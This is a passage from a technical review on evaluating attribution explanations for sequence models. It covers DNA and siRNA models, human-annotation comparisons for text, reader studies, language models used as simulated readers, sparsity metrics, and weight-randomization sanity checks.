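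These numbers evaluate the model rather than the explanation, because a deletion score is by definition the change in the model's output when a letter is deleted. For an attribution method such as DeepLIFT, a low correlation with the assay could come from either the model or the method. One way to separate the two is to correlate the measurements with both the model's own predicted mutation effects and the attributions. If the correlation is 0.6 with the predicted effects and 0.2 with the attributions, the drop comes from the attribution method.

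High agreement with an assay does not show that an explanation is faithful either. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* scored mutations by their influence on a language model's predictions of nucleotides. The model had learned from DNA alone, without measurements of gene activity. On saturation mutagenesis data for nine human promoters, these scores did as well as Borzoi, a leading network trained to predict gene expression. The scores therefore correlate with measured importance even though they don't explain any prediction of expression. If such scores match an assay as well as an attribution does, the attribution's agreement with the assay is weak evidence that it describes its own model.

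Laboratory measurements also have limits. *Simultaneous epigenomic profiling and regulatory activity measurement using e2MPRA* reports correlations between replicates of about 0.95 for the reporter activity of mutated sequences, but only 0.4 to 0.5 for two measures of chromatin, the packaging of DNA in the cell. If noise is independent between replicates, even perfect predictions would correlate with a single chromatin replicate at only about 0.63 to 0.71. Reporter assays also often test a sequence away from its normal place in the genome. Nagai and colleagues note that single substitutions reveal little about how motifs work together.

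A larger but looser comparison uses computational maps of binding sites. In 2019, *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared such a map with DeepLIFT scores for 4 million nucleotides. The researchers sorted the nucleotides by score into 1,910 groups of 2,117. In the highest group, more than 30% of the nucleotides lay in an annotated site. Among groups with clearly positive scores, the correlation between score and overlap with annotated sites was 0.99. However, averaging within groups removes most of the noise, so this correlation does not mean that an individual nucleotide's score is nearly that reliable.

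### Explaining DNABERT-2

Kurth and colleagues combined several of these tests in an evaluation of DNABERT-2, a transformer that divides DNA into tokens of varying length. They adapted AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and compared its explanations with those of convolutional networks, which read single nucleotides. The models were trained to distinguish 251-letter human promoters from other human DNA, and to recognise fruit fly enhancers, which regulate genes from a distance, in sequences with a median length of 2,142 letters. DNABERT-2 was 94% accurate on promoters and 78% on enhancers, compared with 84.6% and 77% for the convolutional networks.

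Much of the relevance in DNABERT-2 went to two special tokens that mark the start and end of the input. These tokens correspond to no particular stretch of DNA, so Kurth and colleagues removed their relevance scores and rescaled the rest. This makes the patterns visible, but it also discards a large part of the relevance.

#### Four ways to convert the scores

The two models' scores have different units, so Kurth and colleagues tried two conversions in each direction. The examples in the table use a six-letter token.

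| Direction | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotides to token | Sum | Letters scoring 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 give the token 0.6 |
| Nucleotides to token | Mean | The same letters give the token 0.1 |
| Token to nucleotides | Pass on | A token scoring 0.6 gives every letter 0.6 |
| Token to nucleotides | Distribute equally | A token scoring 0.6 gives every letter 0.1 |

Summing and equal distribution, which preserve the total relevance, produced lower continuous Jaccard similarities between the two models' explanations than the other two rules, which do not preserve it. Kurth and colleagues suggest that preserving the total dilutes the relevance of important nucleotides. The similarity measure may also contribute to the difference, because it falls when scores differ in size, even if both explanations mark the same places.

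The similarities were mostly positive for promoters, but lower and closer to zero for enhancers. Kurth and colleagues do not report how similar two unrelated explanations would be. This baseline matters because if most scores in both explanations are positive, the similarity will be positive wherever the high scores fall. Comparing DNABERT-2's explanation of one promoter with the convolutional network's explanation of another would provide it. Low similarity would not prove that either explanation is wrong, because the models may use the sequence differently. The two promoter models differ in accuracy by more than nine percentage points, so they can't be using it in exactly the same way.

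#### Masking and motif matches

For the masking test, Kurth and colleagues replaced the 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of nucleotides ranked most important with unknown, random or complementary ones. The type of replacement affected the results. With unknown or complementary nucleotides, DNABERT-2's output generally fell further than the convolutional network's. The main exception was the enhancer task, where the convolutional network's output changed more when only a few nucleotides were replaced. Replacing up to 20% of the sequence, starting with the least important nucleotides, changed both models' outputs very little.

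The contrast between the two orders is good evidence that the rankings contain information about the models. The comparison between the models is harder to interpret, because a larger fall may only mean that DNABERT-2 is more sensitive to damaged input. Random rankings for each model would have helped to test this explanation.

Kurth and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on the scores and searched JASPAR for the resulting patterns. Every pattern from DNABERT-2 matched a known motif. For promoters, both models' explanations highlighted GC boxes, which are motifs rich in G and C. For enhancers, both led to the same top motif, which is associated with repression.

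The GC boxes illustrate the weakness of motif matching. In the promoter data, G and C make up 62% of the letters in the positive sequences and 48% in the negative ones, so a model that only counted Gs and Cs would do well. A faithful explanation of that model would mark GC-rich stretches, which TF-MoDISco could turn into a pattern that resembles a GC box. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that the matched regions may be spurious motifs, though they later conclude from the enhancer results that the models use plausible features "rather than confounding artifacts". One could test this directly by inserting a GC box into neutral sequences and comparing its effect with that of the same letters in shuffled order. Klie and colleagues included such a shuffled control in their TATA box experiment.

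### Faithful explanations of a wrong model

Small interfering RNAs (siRNAs) are short RNA molecules that silence a chosen gene, and several are approved drugs. Designers use models to predict how well a candidate will work, and may use attributions to decide which nucleotides to change. *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) proposes a test to run before synthesising the edited molecule.

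Their explanation is the size of the gradient at each of the 19 positions in the siRNA. For each position i, the test averages the change in the prediction over the three possible substitutions:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b\neq x_i}\big|f(x)-f(x_{i\leftarrow b})\big|$$

Here x with the subscript i←b is the sequence with letter b at position i. The test averages Δ over the three highest-scoring positions and compares the result with that of 50 random control sets of three positions with the same letters, such as two Gs and an A. The letters are matched because a model may react more to changes in some letters than in others, wherever they are. An explanation passes if its positions beat the average control in more than half the sequences, and the difference is statistically significant and not too small.

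Khodagholi and Yousefi divided each of four datasets into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The explanations passed in 19 of the 20 cases. On the largest dataset, collected by Huesken and colleagues, the top positions beat the controls in 85.2% of sequences. With controls also matched for region of the molecule, the figure was 78.3%, so the result isn't just due to the ends being sensitive. Top positions from shuffled scores beat the controls 49.3% of the time, and those from a network with random weights did so 51.2% of the time, both close to chance, as expected.

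The most informative results come from applying a model to a different dataset. Three of the four datasets mostly measure messenger RNA, and the fourth measures the light-emitting protein made from a single luciferase gene. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen effective siRNA above an ineffective one, so 0.5 is chance. The "Mixed" dataset was compiled from seven smaller studies.

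| Trained on | Applied to | AUC | Top positions beat controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huesken | Mixed | 0.773 | 98.5% |
| Mixed | Luciferase | 0.497 | 97.5% |
| Huesken | Luciferase | 0.535 | 100% |
| Luciferase | Huesken | 0.490 | 9.5% |
| Luciferase | Mixed | 0.510 | 7.6% |

Khodagholi and Yousefi call the second and third rows "faithful-but-wrong". The explanations correctly identify the positions that the model is sensitive to, mostly the first four, but the model's predictions are close to useless. A designer who followed these explanations would edit letters that change the model's predictions but may have no effect in the cell. The perturbation test cannot detect this problem without measurements of how well the siRNAs work in the new setting.

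In the last two rows the explanations are inverted, meaning that the top positions matter less to the model than the controls do. Khodagholi and Yousefi point out that the luciferase model learned to rely on positions 9 to 11, while the other datasets depend on the start of the molecule. That would explain the poor predictions but not the inversion, because changing the positions the model relies on should change its output on any dataset. The gradient must therefore be a poor measure of what matters to the model on these sequences, even though it passed all five tests on luciferase data. One possible reason is that the model also receives features calculated from the sequence, such as its GC content. The gradient holds these fixed, while the test recalculates them after each substitution.

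A sequence of 19 positions has only 57 possible single substitutions, so a designer could compute the effect of each one without using the gradient. The test is more useful for long sequences, where computing every effect would be slow.

### Explanations that expose an assay's bias

Sometimes an explanation fails to match known biology because the model has learned something true about the experiment. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) show this with a method called PISA in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*. Their networks predict a measurement at every position along a stretch of DNA. Ordinary attributions reduce this profile to one number before scoring the input, but PISA explains each output position separately, giving a grid of values for the effect of input letter i on the output at position j. They estimate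 these values with DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values.

McAnany and colleagues first examined a network trained on ATAC-seq data from fruit fly embryos. Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, prefers certain sequences, and this preference affects the signal only very close to where Tn5 cuts. In the grid, the preference formed a bright diagonal band that overshadowed the fainter vertical stripes from three binding sites for the protein Zelda. The grid for a network trained on closed DNA, where there is little accessibility to learn, showed only the band. After correction for the enzyme's preference, only the effects of the Zelda sites remained. The original explanation would have scored worse in a comparison with known motifs because of the band, even though the band accurately described the model.

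They then used the explanations to correct another assay, MNase-seq, which maps nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA wraps around. The assay's enzyme strongly prefers A and T. The network predicted the left and right ends of each DNA fragment separately. A letter that helps position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a letter that affects only one end is probably attracting the enzyme. They therefore isolated the enzyme's preference by shifting one grid by 179 letters and taking the difference between the two. Explanations of the original network had mixed enzyme patterns with real motifs, while explanations of the corrected network yielded recognisable motifs, such as those of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1.

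The choice of output can also hide a real effect. Repeats of the letters CA lower accessibility at their centre and raise it on either side, so the two effects can cancel in the total. For one such repeat, the standard attribution showed no signal, while PISA showed both effects. When McAnany and colleagues computationally mutated 712 of these repeats, the central dip flattened but the total hardly changed. *ChromBPNet* reports a related effect for DNase-seq, another accessibility assay. Explanations of the predicted total mostly highlighted known motifs, while explanations of the predicted shape also reflected the enzyme's sequence preference. The same network can therefore look more or less biologically sensible depending on which output someone explains.

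### Human highlights in text

For text, the outside evidence is usually the words that people highlight. The ERASER benchmark, whose masking scores appeared earlier, collects these highlights for film reviews, claim checking and other tasks. In HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew and colleagues published in 2021, annotators marked the words that led them to judge a social media post hateful or offensive.

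Overlap scores depend on what counts as a match. Suppose an annotator marks a phrase of ten words and an explanation marks only four of them. The explanation's precision is 1, because all its words are in the phrase, and its recall is 0.4. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.57. The ERASER benchmark also divides the number of words the two selections share by the number that appear in at least one of them, which gives 0.4 here. ERASER requires more than 0.5 for a match, so the explanation gets no credit on this measure. Attributions have no fixed cutoff for selecting words, so ERASER measures their precision and recall across all possible cutoffs.

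When the reference is a ranking, researchers can compare it with an explanation's ranking using rank-biased overlap, which measures how much the two lists share in their top one, top two, top three words and so on, giving the most weight to the top. Joshi and colleagues used this score to compare the two annotators who checked their GPT-4.1 rankings. The annotators scored between 0.61 and 0.72 against each other, depending on the type of text, so an explanation that scores 0.65 against one annotator agrees with that annotator about as well as another person would. On the HateXplain posts, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.54 against the annotators, below the 0.62 they scored against each other.

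High overlap with human annotations can also hide a serious fault in the classifier. For one hateful post about refugees, GPT-4.1 ranked "refugees" as the most important word, and a human annotator might well do the same. If a classifier labeled every mention of refugees as hateful, a faithful explanation of its decision would mark the same word and score well. Finding the fault would require looking at neutral posts about refugees, where annotators have marked nothing because nothing is hateful.

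### Separating the model's errors from the explanation's

The main objection to all these comparisons is that they test the model and the explanation together. A match shows that the explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is wrong, the model is wrong or the annotation is incomplete.

Biologists reply that the ambiguity shrinks as the model improves. If a network accurately predicts experiments it has never seen, including the effects of destroying a binding site, it must be using that site or something that changes with it, so an explanation that ignores the site is probably wrong. This argument is good, but it needs a stricter test than accuracy on held-out data. Nagai and colleagues warn that similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so even holding out a whole chromosome can overstate how well a model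 generalises. The siRNA models were reasonably accurate on new sequences from their own datasets but failed on the luciferase assay.

Experiments that change the sequence are more convincing. McAnany and colleagues used their corrected network to choose three mutations that should move a nucleosome in yeast. Two of the mutations created an Abf1 motif, which the attribution highlighted. When the researchers edited the yeast genome, the nucleosome moved as predicted. Of two further designs, only one behaved as predicted. Such results support what the network learned about which sequences matter, although McAnany and colleagues note that PISA cannot identify the proteins responsible.

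The objection is much weaker if researchers mutate the same site both in the laboratory and in the model's input, and check whether the explanation marks it.

| Measured activity changes | Predicted activity changes | Explanation marks the site | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Model and explanation are both right |
| Yes | Yes | No | The explanation missed something the model uses |
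| Yes | No | No | The model missed the site, and the explanation is faithful |
| Yes | No | Yes | The explanation is plausible but unfaithful |
| No | Yes | Yes | The explanation is faithful to a model that is wrong |

A comparison with known functional sites uses only the first and third columns. It would count the fourth row as a success and the fifth as a failure, but a test of faithfulness should do the opposite. The second column takes only a few extra runs of the model. It can mislead when a sequence contains two copies of a motif, so researchers should also mutate both together. The measurements in the first column are expensive, and dense ones exist for only a small number of regulatory sequences. For text, the closest equivalent to these measurements is to edit the review and ask people whether it is still favourable.

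## Asking whether people can read and use the explanation

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still be useless to the person reading it. People ask for explanations to learn things such as whether to trust a prediction, how to repair a model or which stretch of DNA to mutate next. On this view, the natural test is to give the explanation to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups understand the model.

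Readers may misunderstand what the model did even when the scores are accurate, and only a test with readers can detect this. Researchers can also use these tests to compare explanations in different formats, including coloured text, lists of rules and paragraphs of prose. Comprehensiveness can't be used for all of these because it needs a set of marked tokens.

The result depends heavily on what researchers ask readers to do. Readers may have to say whether they like or trust the explanation, predict the model's output (known as simulation), or use the explanation for a task, such as finding an error in the model.

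### Liking and trust

Ratings are the easiest human data to collect. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to judge two kinds of explanation for a detector of fake reviews. One kind highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation. The other was prose written by a language model prompted with the cues that ten interviewees said they used to judge reviews, such as experiential detail and emotional plausibility. Participants rated the prose as easier to understand, more satisfying, more trustworthy and more persuasive.

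People evidently like explanations that resemble their own reasoning. But a written explanation that cites a lack of personal detail would be persuasive whether or not the detector responds to personal detail, so we can't tell from the ratings whether anyone learned how the detector works.

The same limit applies to the study of *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tool that lets users choose which segments of a text to score. Participants perceived its explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), five medical experts each classified 200 articles and rated how helpful the highlighted words were. In another phase, they could change the highlighting or switch it off. Choosing to leave it on is better evidence of usefulness than a high rating, although it is still a preference.

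People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how well they understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 and predict what the model would do. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. There may be a small relationship, but the ratings can't replace the predictions.

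### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Their main test had four steps:

1. The student studies 16 examples with the model's predictions.
2. The student predicts the model's output for new examples.
3. The student returns to the original 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs from step 2 again, without explanations.

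In the main test, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not do well just by judging the reviews correctly. In a variant, students saw a review and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the review. They did this with and without an explanation of the original prediction.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the text model's output correctly 62.7% of the time. The five explanation methods changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. But the study was small, and the 95% interval for LIME runs from about −9 to +11 points, so a useful effect is still possible. LIME did help students predict the output of a model that estimated income from a table of personal details, raising their accuracy by 11.3 points. Some of that gain might have come from practice,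 since no group repeated the test without explanations.

In one failure, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be favourable. An edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction became unfavourable. LIME had given its five chosen words weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so its output gave readers no reason to expect these edits to change the prediction. After people saw explanations from the various methods, only seven of their 13 responses were correct. A reader could have understood LIME's output perfectly and still been wrong, so a poor simulation score doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is hard to read.

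Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought simulation was too hard to reveal partial understanding. They recruited 173 crowdworkers and used models that detect fake hotel reviews. Participants guessed the model's prediction for each review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience described. They saw explanations in the training rounds but not in the test rounds. The table gives the results for a BERT classifier.

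| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence during test (points) | Predictions reversed during test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear model | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses. The editing task distinguished between the methods much better, and the group given the cue words clearly outperformed the group given no explanation. The weights and cue words came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a large set of reviews.

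LIME failed even though people used its highlights. More than half of the first deletions and substitutions in the LIME group fell on the 20% of words that it highlighted most strongly, but these edits did relatively little to lower BERT's confidence. The cue words probably helped because they described how BERT behaves across many reviews, whereas a highlight applies to one review and the reader has to work out what it implies for the next.

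Evidence from other tasks is also discouraging for highlights. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which people classified short biographies and other cases with a model's help. Showing them similar examples improved their accuracy overall, but highlighting important features did not. Arora and colleagues cite a study of house-price models in which participants could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and could not correct any model's mistakes.

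### How people misread coloured words

When an explanation highlights words, a darker colour means a more important word. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people interpret the colours correctly. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short review sentences with coloured words and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. The colours were random, so the researchers could check whether anything else about the words affected the 7,500 ratings.

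Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But among words of the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have a larger patch of colour, which may explain the rise. Words in long sentences received lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words received higher ones, apparently because participants confused what mattered to the model with what would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. This confusion would be most harmful with a classifier that relies on "the" and "a", because readers would discount the words that reveal the fault.

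The word-length effect reappeared with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people who saw real integrated gradients scores. Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect. Schuff and colleagues also corrected the colours to offset the expected misreading, which reduced the drift in people's ratings during the experiment.

A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase, while darker unrelated neighbours made a word seem less important. The pattern changed when the colours came from SHAP scores, and the effect within phrases came from the word on the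 right. These effects were small compared with the effect of colour. Still, they are a reason to give a phrase one score, since readers partly combine its words anyway.

### Language models as substitute readers

Human studies are slow and expensive. The one by Arora and colleagues took each participant 90 minutes and cost about $4,000 for a single task. *ConSim* (2025) therefore proposed using language models in place of human readers to find out cheaply which explanations are worth testing with people. The language model studies a classifier's predictions together with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts.

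Two of its designers later found that language models can often predict a classifier's output without seeing any examples or explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the task description and the class names. On several datasets, the language models still predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a language model has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It can do this by solving the task itself and making the same mistakes on difficult texts.

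Adding explanations, including LIME's word scores, changed the predictions only slightly. The gains were clearest when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents the language model from answering directly, but explanations then score higher if they reveal which class is which. The language models in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might use explanations better, but it would also be better at the task without them.

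Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found larger effects in question answering. They gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, then had it predict that model's answer to a different question about the passage. The table shows how much each explanation of the original answer increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, averaged over three models.

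| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and the most important word in it | 8.6 |
| Most important word | −0.3 |
| Selected evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2.1 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |

Sentences were much more useful than single words, and fluent rewriting added little. This supports using longer segments and is another reason not to judge explanations by how well they read. But an explanation may improve predictions by clarifying the passage rather than by giving insight into the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

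In the broadest comparison with people, Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 language models and measured how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched the human participants' ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.65. It was highest for film recommendations (0.76) and lowest for advice to rejected loan applicants (0.51).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, and three of those rankings correlate at 0.5 or higher with the human ranking, so a random ranking would do that well half the time. More importantly for sequence models, none of the five main comparisons used highlighted text. Kenny and colleagues adapted the biography task but left it out of the main results because the language models were already so accurate without help. They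 recommend extra caution with text classification and see language models as a supplement to human studies.

An earlier comparison, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), was less favourable. Language models correctly rated having no explanation below having one, but their ratings differed significantly from people's on most measures. People can also overrate long words in a coloured display because those words have larger patches of colour. A language model that receives the attributions as written numbers isn't exposed to this effect, so it can't be used to detect it.

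### Why DNA is harder

Nearly all this evidence comes from text that anyone can read. A layperson who sees "superb" highlighted in a review can tell that the model may be responding to praise, but can't judge whether an explanation that highlights the token ACTGCC makes sense.

Experts do better, but mainly by looking for motifs they already know. A biologist may recognise a TATA box and dismiss an unfamiliar pattern as noise, even if the model used it. The participant who doubted the red full stop reacted similarly, but the problem matters more in genomics because biologists often hope to discover unfamiliar patterns.

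Sequence length is the other obstacle. The classifier that Berman and colleagues explained with learned masks takes 1,500 nucleotides at a time, and their test set contains about 155 million. A biologist can inspect only a few sequences, which may be unrepresentative. Simulation in its usual form wouldn't work either, because nobody can predict from 1,500 letters which of 1,878 genera the model will output, even with highlights.

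The editing test may adapt better. Biologists could study some sequences with explanations, then try to change the model's predictions on new sequences shown without explanations, while a control group studies only the predictions. As with DNA, people have little idea which features the model uses to detect fake hotel reviews, and they identify the fakes only about 60% of the time. A list of cue words helped them, and the closest genomic equivalent is a list of motifs that a tool such as TF-MoDISco compiles from many explanations. Such a list might therefore be more useful to biologists than highlights on individual sequences, though this needs testing.

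The display also matters for DNA. DNABERT-2 uses tokens of different lengths, so colouring whole tokens could reintroduce the word-length effect. Every letter in a sequence logo has the same width, so a logo avoids this effect, much as a bar chart does.

### Numbers that stand in for readability

Without readers, researchers often measure the shape of an explanation and assume that a simpler shape is easier to read. Sparsity means that only a few tokens have substantial scores. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is one way to quantify it. Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread. If a₁ to aₙ are the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs and sorted from smallest to largest, and pᵢ is each score's share of the total, then

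$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,a_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

A high Gini index and a low entropy both indicate a concentrated explanation. Neither formula uses token positions, so if two explanations of a 20-token sequence each give five tokens a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, they have the same Gini index and the same entropy, wherever those five tokens are.

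| Measure | One block (tokens 8 to 12) | Scattered (tokens 2, 6, 11, 15 and 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Number of segments | 1 | 5 |

Only the segment count distinguishes them. But an explanation that marks all 20 tokens also has one segment, so the count means little without the segment lengths. For attributions, the count also depends on the score cutoff used to choose which tokens are marked.

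Kurth and colleagues used the Gini index and entropy to compare DNABERT-2's explanations with those of a convolutional network. On promoters, the same DNABERT-2 explanations had an average entropy of 3.63 with scores per token and 5.22 with scores per nucleotide. Dividing each token's score equally among five nucleotides raises the entropy by ln 5, or 1.61, which accounts for essentially the whole difference. Entropies are therefore comparable only when the units match. The Gini index hardly changed, at 0.42 and 0.41.

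Entropy H is easier to interpret when converted to e^H, the equivalent number of equally important units. An entropy of 5.22 corresponds to about 185 nucleotides out of 251, and the convolutional network's 5.06 to about 158. By this measure, neither model's explanations single out a few important nucleotides. Kurth and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two are similar in complexity, but that doesn't make either of them easy to read.

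These measures also ignore the content of the marked tokens, so a block of five random nucleotides gets the same scores as a block containing a GATA motif. They don't measure whether anyone reads the display correctly or can use it. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown that any automated metric correlates with a human measure of explanation quality.

### Whether readability costs faithfulness

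Some improvements in readability cost nothing. Replacing colours with a bar chart changes how people see the scores but leaves the scores alone.

Changing which tokens the explanation marks, however, can make it less faithful, depending on the model. If a model relies on the five adjacent tokens in the example above, a single block is both the most readable explanation and a faithful one. If it relies on the five scattered tokens, no block of five can include more than two of them, and a block containing all five would cover 18 of the 20 tokens. A method that always produces blocks would have to leave out most of the evidence or mark almost everything. Real models probably fall between these cases. When Sun and colleagues compared explanations of equal length on text, removing the marked spans was never the most effective way to change the prediction, as one would expect if their models often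 relied on scattered words.

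## Checking explanations for consistency across models and sequences

An explanation that people find easy to read may have nothing to do with what the model learned. Researchers can test for this by replacing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones and explaining the same input again. If the original explanation reflected what the network learned, the new one should look completely different. An explanation should stay much the same, however, when only something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the training examples.

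These checks don't require researchers to know which tokens matter or to hide any of them, so the network reads only ordinary inputs, such as a review or a stretch of DNA. Researchers also don't have to agree on a definition of importance. Under any definition, an explanation can't describe what a network learned if a network that learned nothing gets the same explanation.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

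Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized a trained network's weights one layer at a time, from output to input, and compared the explanation at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

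The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Its pictures had looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input image, but the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original ones. One-hot DNA should largely avoid this problem, since every position contains a single 1 and multiplying by the input therefore gives no position more weight than another.

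The results for text seem contradictory. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized a BERT classifier of film-review sentences from the top down. The similarity between the old and new integrated gradients fell to about zero as soon as the top layer was random. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) randomized only the layers on top of four pretrained language models. They compared the top 25% of tokens before and after, measuring overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table gives averages over 16 combinations of model and dataset, along with the overlap between two trained models that differed only in their random starting weights. Two random selections would overlap by about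 0.14.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomized models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Part of the contradiction probably comes from the signs of the scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared signed scores, but for the gradient and integrated gradients, Zafar and colleagues used the length of each token's vector, which has no sign. Suppose the lower layers turn "superb" into 3, "dull" into −2 and "the" into 0, and the top layer multiplies their sum by 1 to get the score for "favourable". The three words contribute 3, −2 and 0. If a random weight of −0.8 replaces the 1, they contribute −2.4, 1.6 and 0, so the signs reverse but the order by size stays the same.

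Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that explanations of the randomized models scored better on a masking test than random rankings. This criticism seems mistaken, because a faithful explanation of a random network should identify the tokens that network responds to. The finding does show, however, that a good masking score is not evidence that the model learned anything.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a different kind of explanation. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, and had a language model describe each feature. The descriptions often predicted where a feature was active about as well in random networks as in trained ones. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one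 or a few distinct tokens, so they were probably easy to describe correctly.

### Why a faithful method can fail the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the randomization test but beat the gradient in a test that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. The researchers give two reasons for the conflicting results.

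One is that the test rewards noise. The usual similarity measure for images contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two explanations, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the method passes. A method that returned random scores would do extremely well.

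The other reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful explanation must give the lake a low score both before and after randomization. The same applies to the text models of Zafar and colleagues, which kept their pretrained layers. This argument is a weaker defence of a method whose explanations stay the same when every layer is random.

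The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. In *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 evaluation of explanations for heart-signal classifiers, most methods produced explanations with near-zero correlation to their originals after randomization, but the gradient did not, even when the whole model was randomized. Results on photographs therefore can't replace running the test on the sequence model of interest.

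### Training again from a new seed

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT to distinguish news from opinion articles, using 200 different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They explained the models' predictions for two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation. The correlation between different models' explanations was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Among the 50 most accurate models, it was only slightly higher, at 0.18 and 0.47. For one article, the explanations from two seeds emphasized punctuation and conjunctions, while those from another emphasized words such as "parties" and "government".

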